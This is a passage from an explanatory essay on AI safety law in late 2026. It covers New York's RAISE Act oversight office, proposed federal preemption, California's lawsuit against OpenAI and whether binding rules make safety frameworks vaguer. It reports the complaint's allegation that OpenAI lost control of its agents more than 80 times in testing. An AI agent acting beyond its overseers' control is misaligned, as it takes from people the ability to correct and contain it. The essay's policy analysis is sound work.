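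In New York, a new office receives companies' reports, and it was just getting started in the autumn of 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). How much the law renews safety-review practices will depend on whether the staff of the office and the unit have the time and expertise to question what companies send them.

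In Europe, the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it, according to Gallagher.

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A broad federal bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

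### California's case against OpenAI

California has also used older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its own internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its security was inadequate. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

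Bonta wants a court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company also pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July.

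A court has yet to test these allegations. Unlike SB 53, the case could bring internal messages and policies into the open if it goes ahead, which would help to establish why staff let the agents continue in June. It could also cost the company profits worth far more than a $1 million fine, so the company would have to take more account of damage to outsiders when deciding whether to skip a week of review.

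### Do binding rules become weaker rules?

Legal force could also make the rules worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to put less in it. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had finished three days late. That admission would have been much more awkward if the deadline had been legally binding, a risk the company could have avoided by promising only to test "at appropriate intervals".

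There is some evidence that legal risk encourages companies to write more vaguely about safety. Anthropic gave California a much thinner document than its main policy. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026, the second month of the state's law, a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over the wording of detailed promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators. The timing fits a response to legal risk, although OpenAI also needed to explain how it met European rules.

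But the law doesn't explain the most important weakening so far. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from a policy it hadn't submitted to California, and its leaders cited competitors and unachievable goals. The law also sets a minimum of sorts for companies that might otherwise publish nothing. A thin framework may be the only one a careless company has, although a careful company can publish one and still keep better voluntary practices.

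In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This counts against a simple version of the claim. OpenAI had good reason to look responsible, since it had disclosed the attack a month earlier, but a stricter law would also bind its rivals. Companies may fear strict rules less when the rules apply to everyone. Under a law that lets each company write its own rules, a company that writes strict ones has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

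If so, legal force weakens the rules mainly because the companies write them. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to find ways to achieve them. She describes the opposing view of Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define good ones. His argument is reasonable for technical tests, which can become outdated within a year, but it applies less to requirements such as giving testers a minimum amount of time or letting an outsider read the full results.

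Researchers could measure the effect by counting the specific, checkable promises in each company's documents before and after the laws took effect, and comparing companies above and below the $500 million limit. A state could also require each company to comply with the strictest policy it has published. Anthropic would then have to follow the stricter of its two documents, although it could avoid this by deleting that document.
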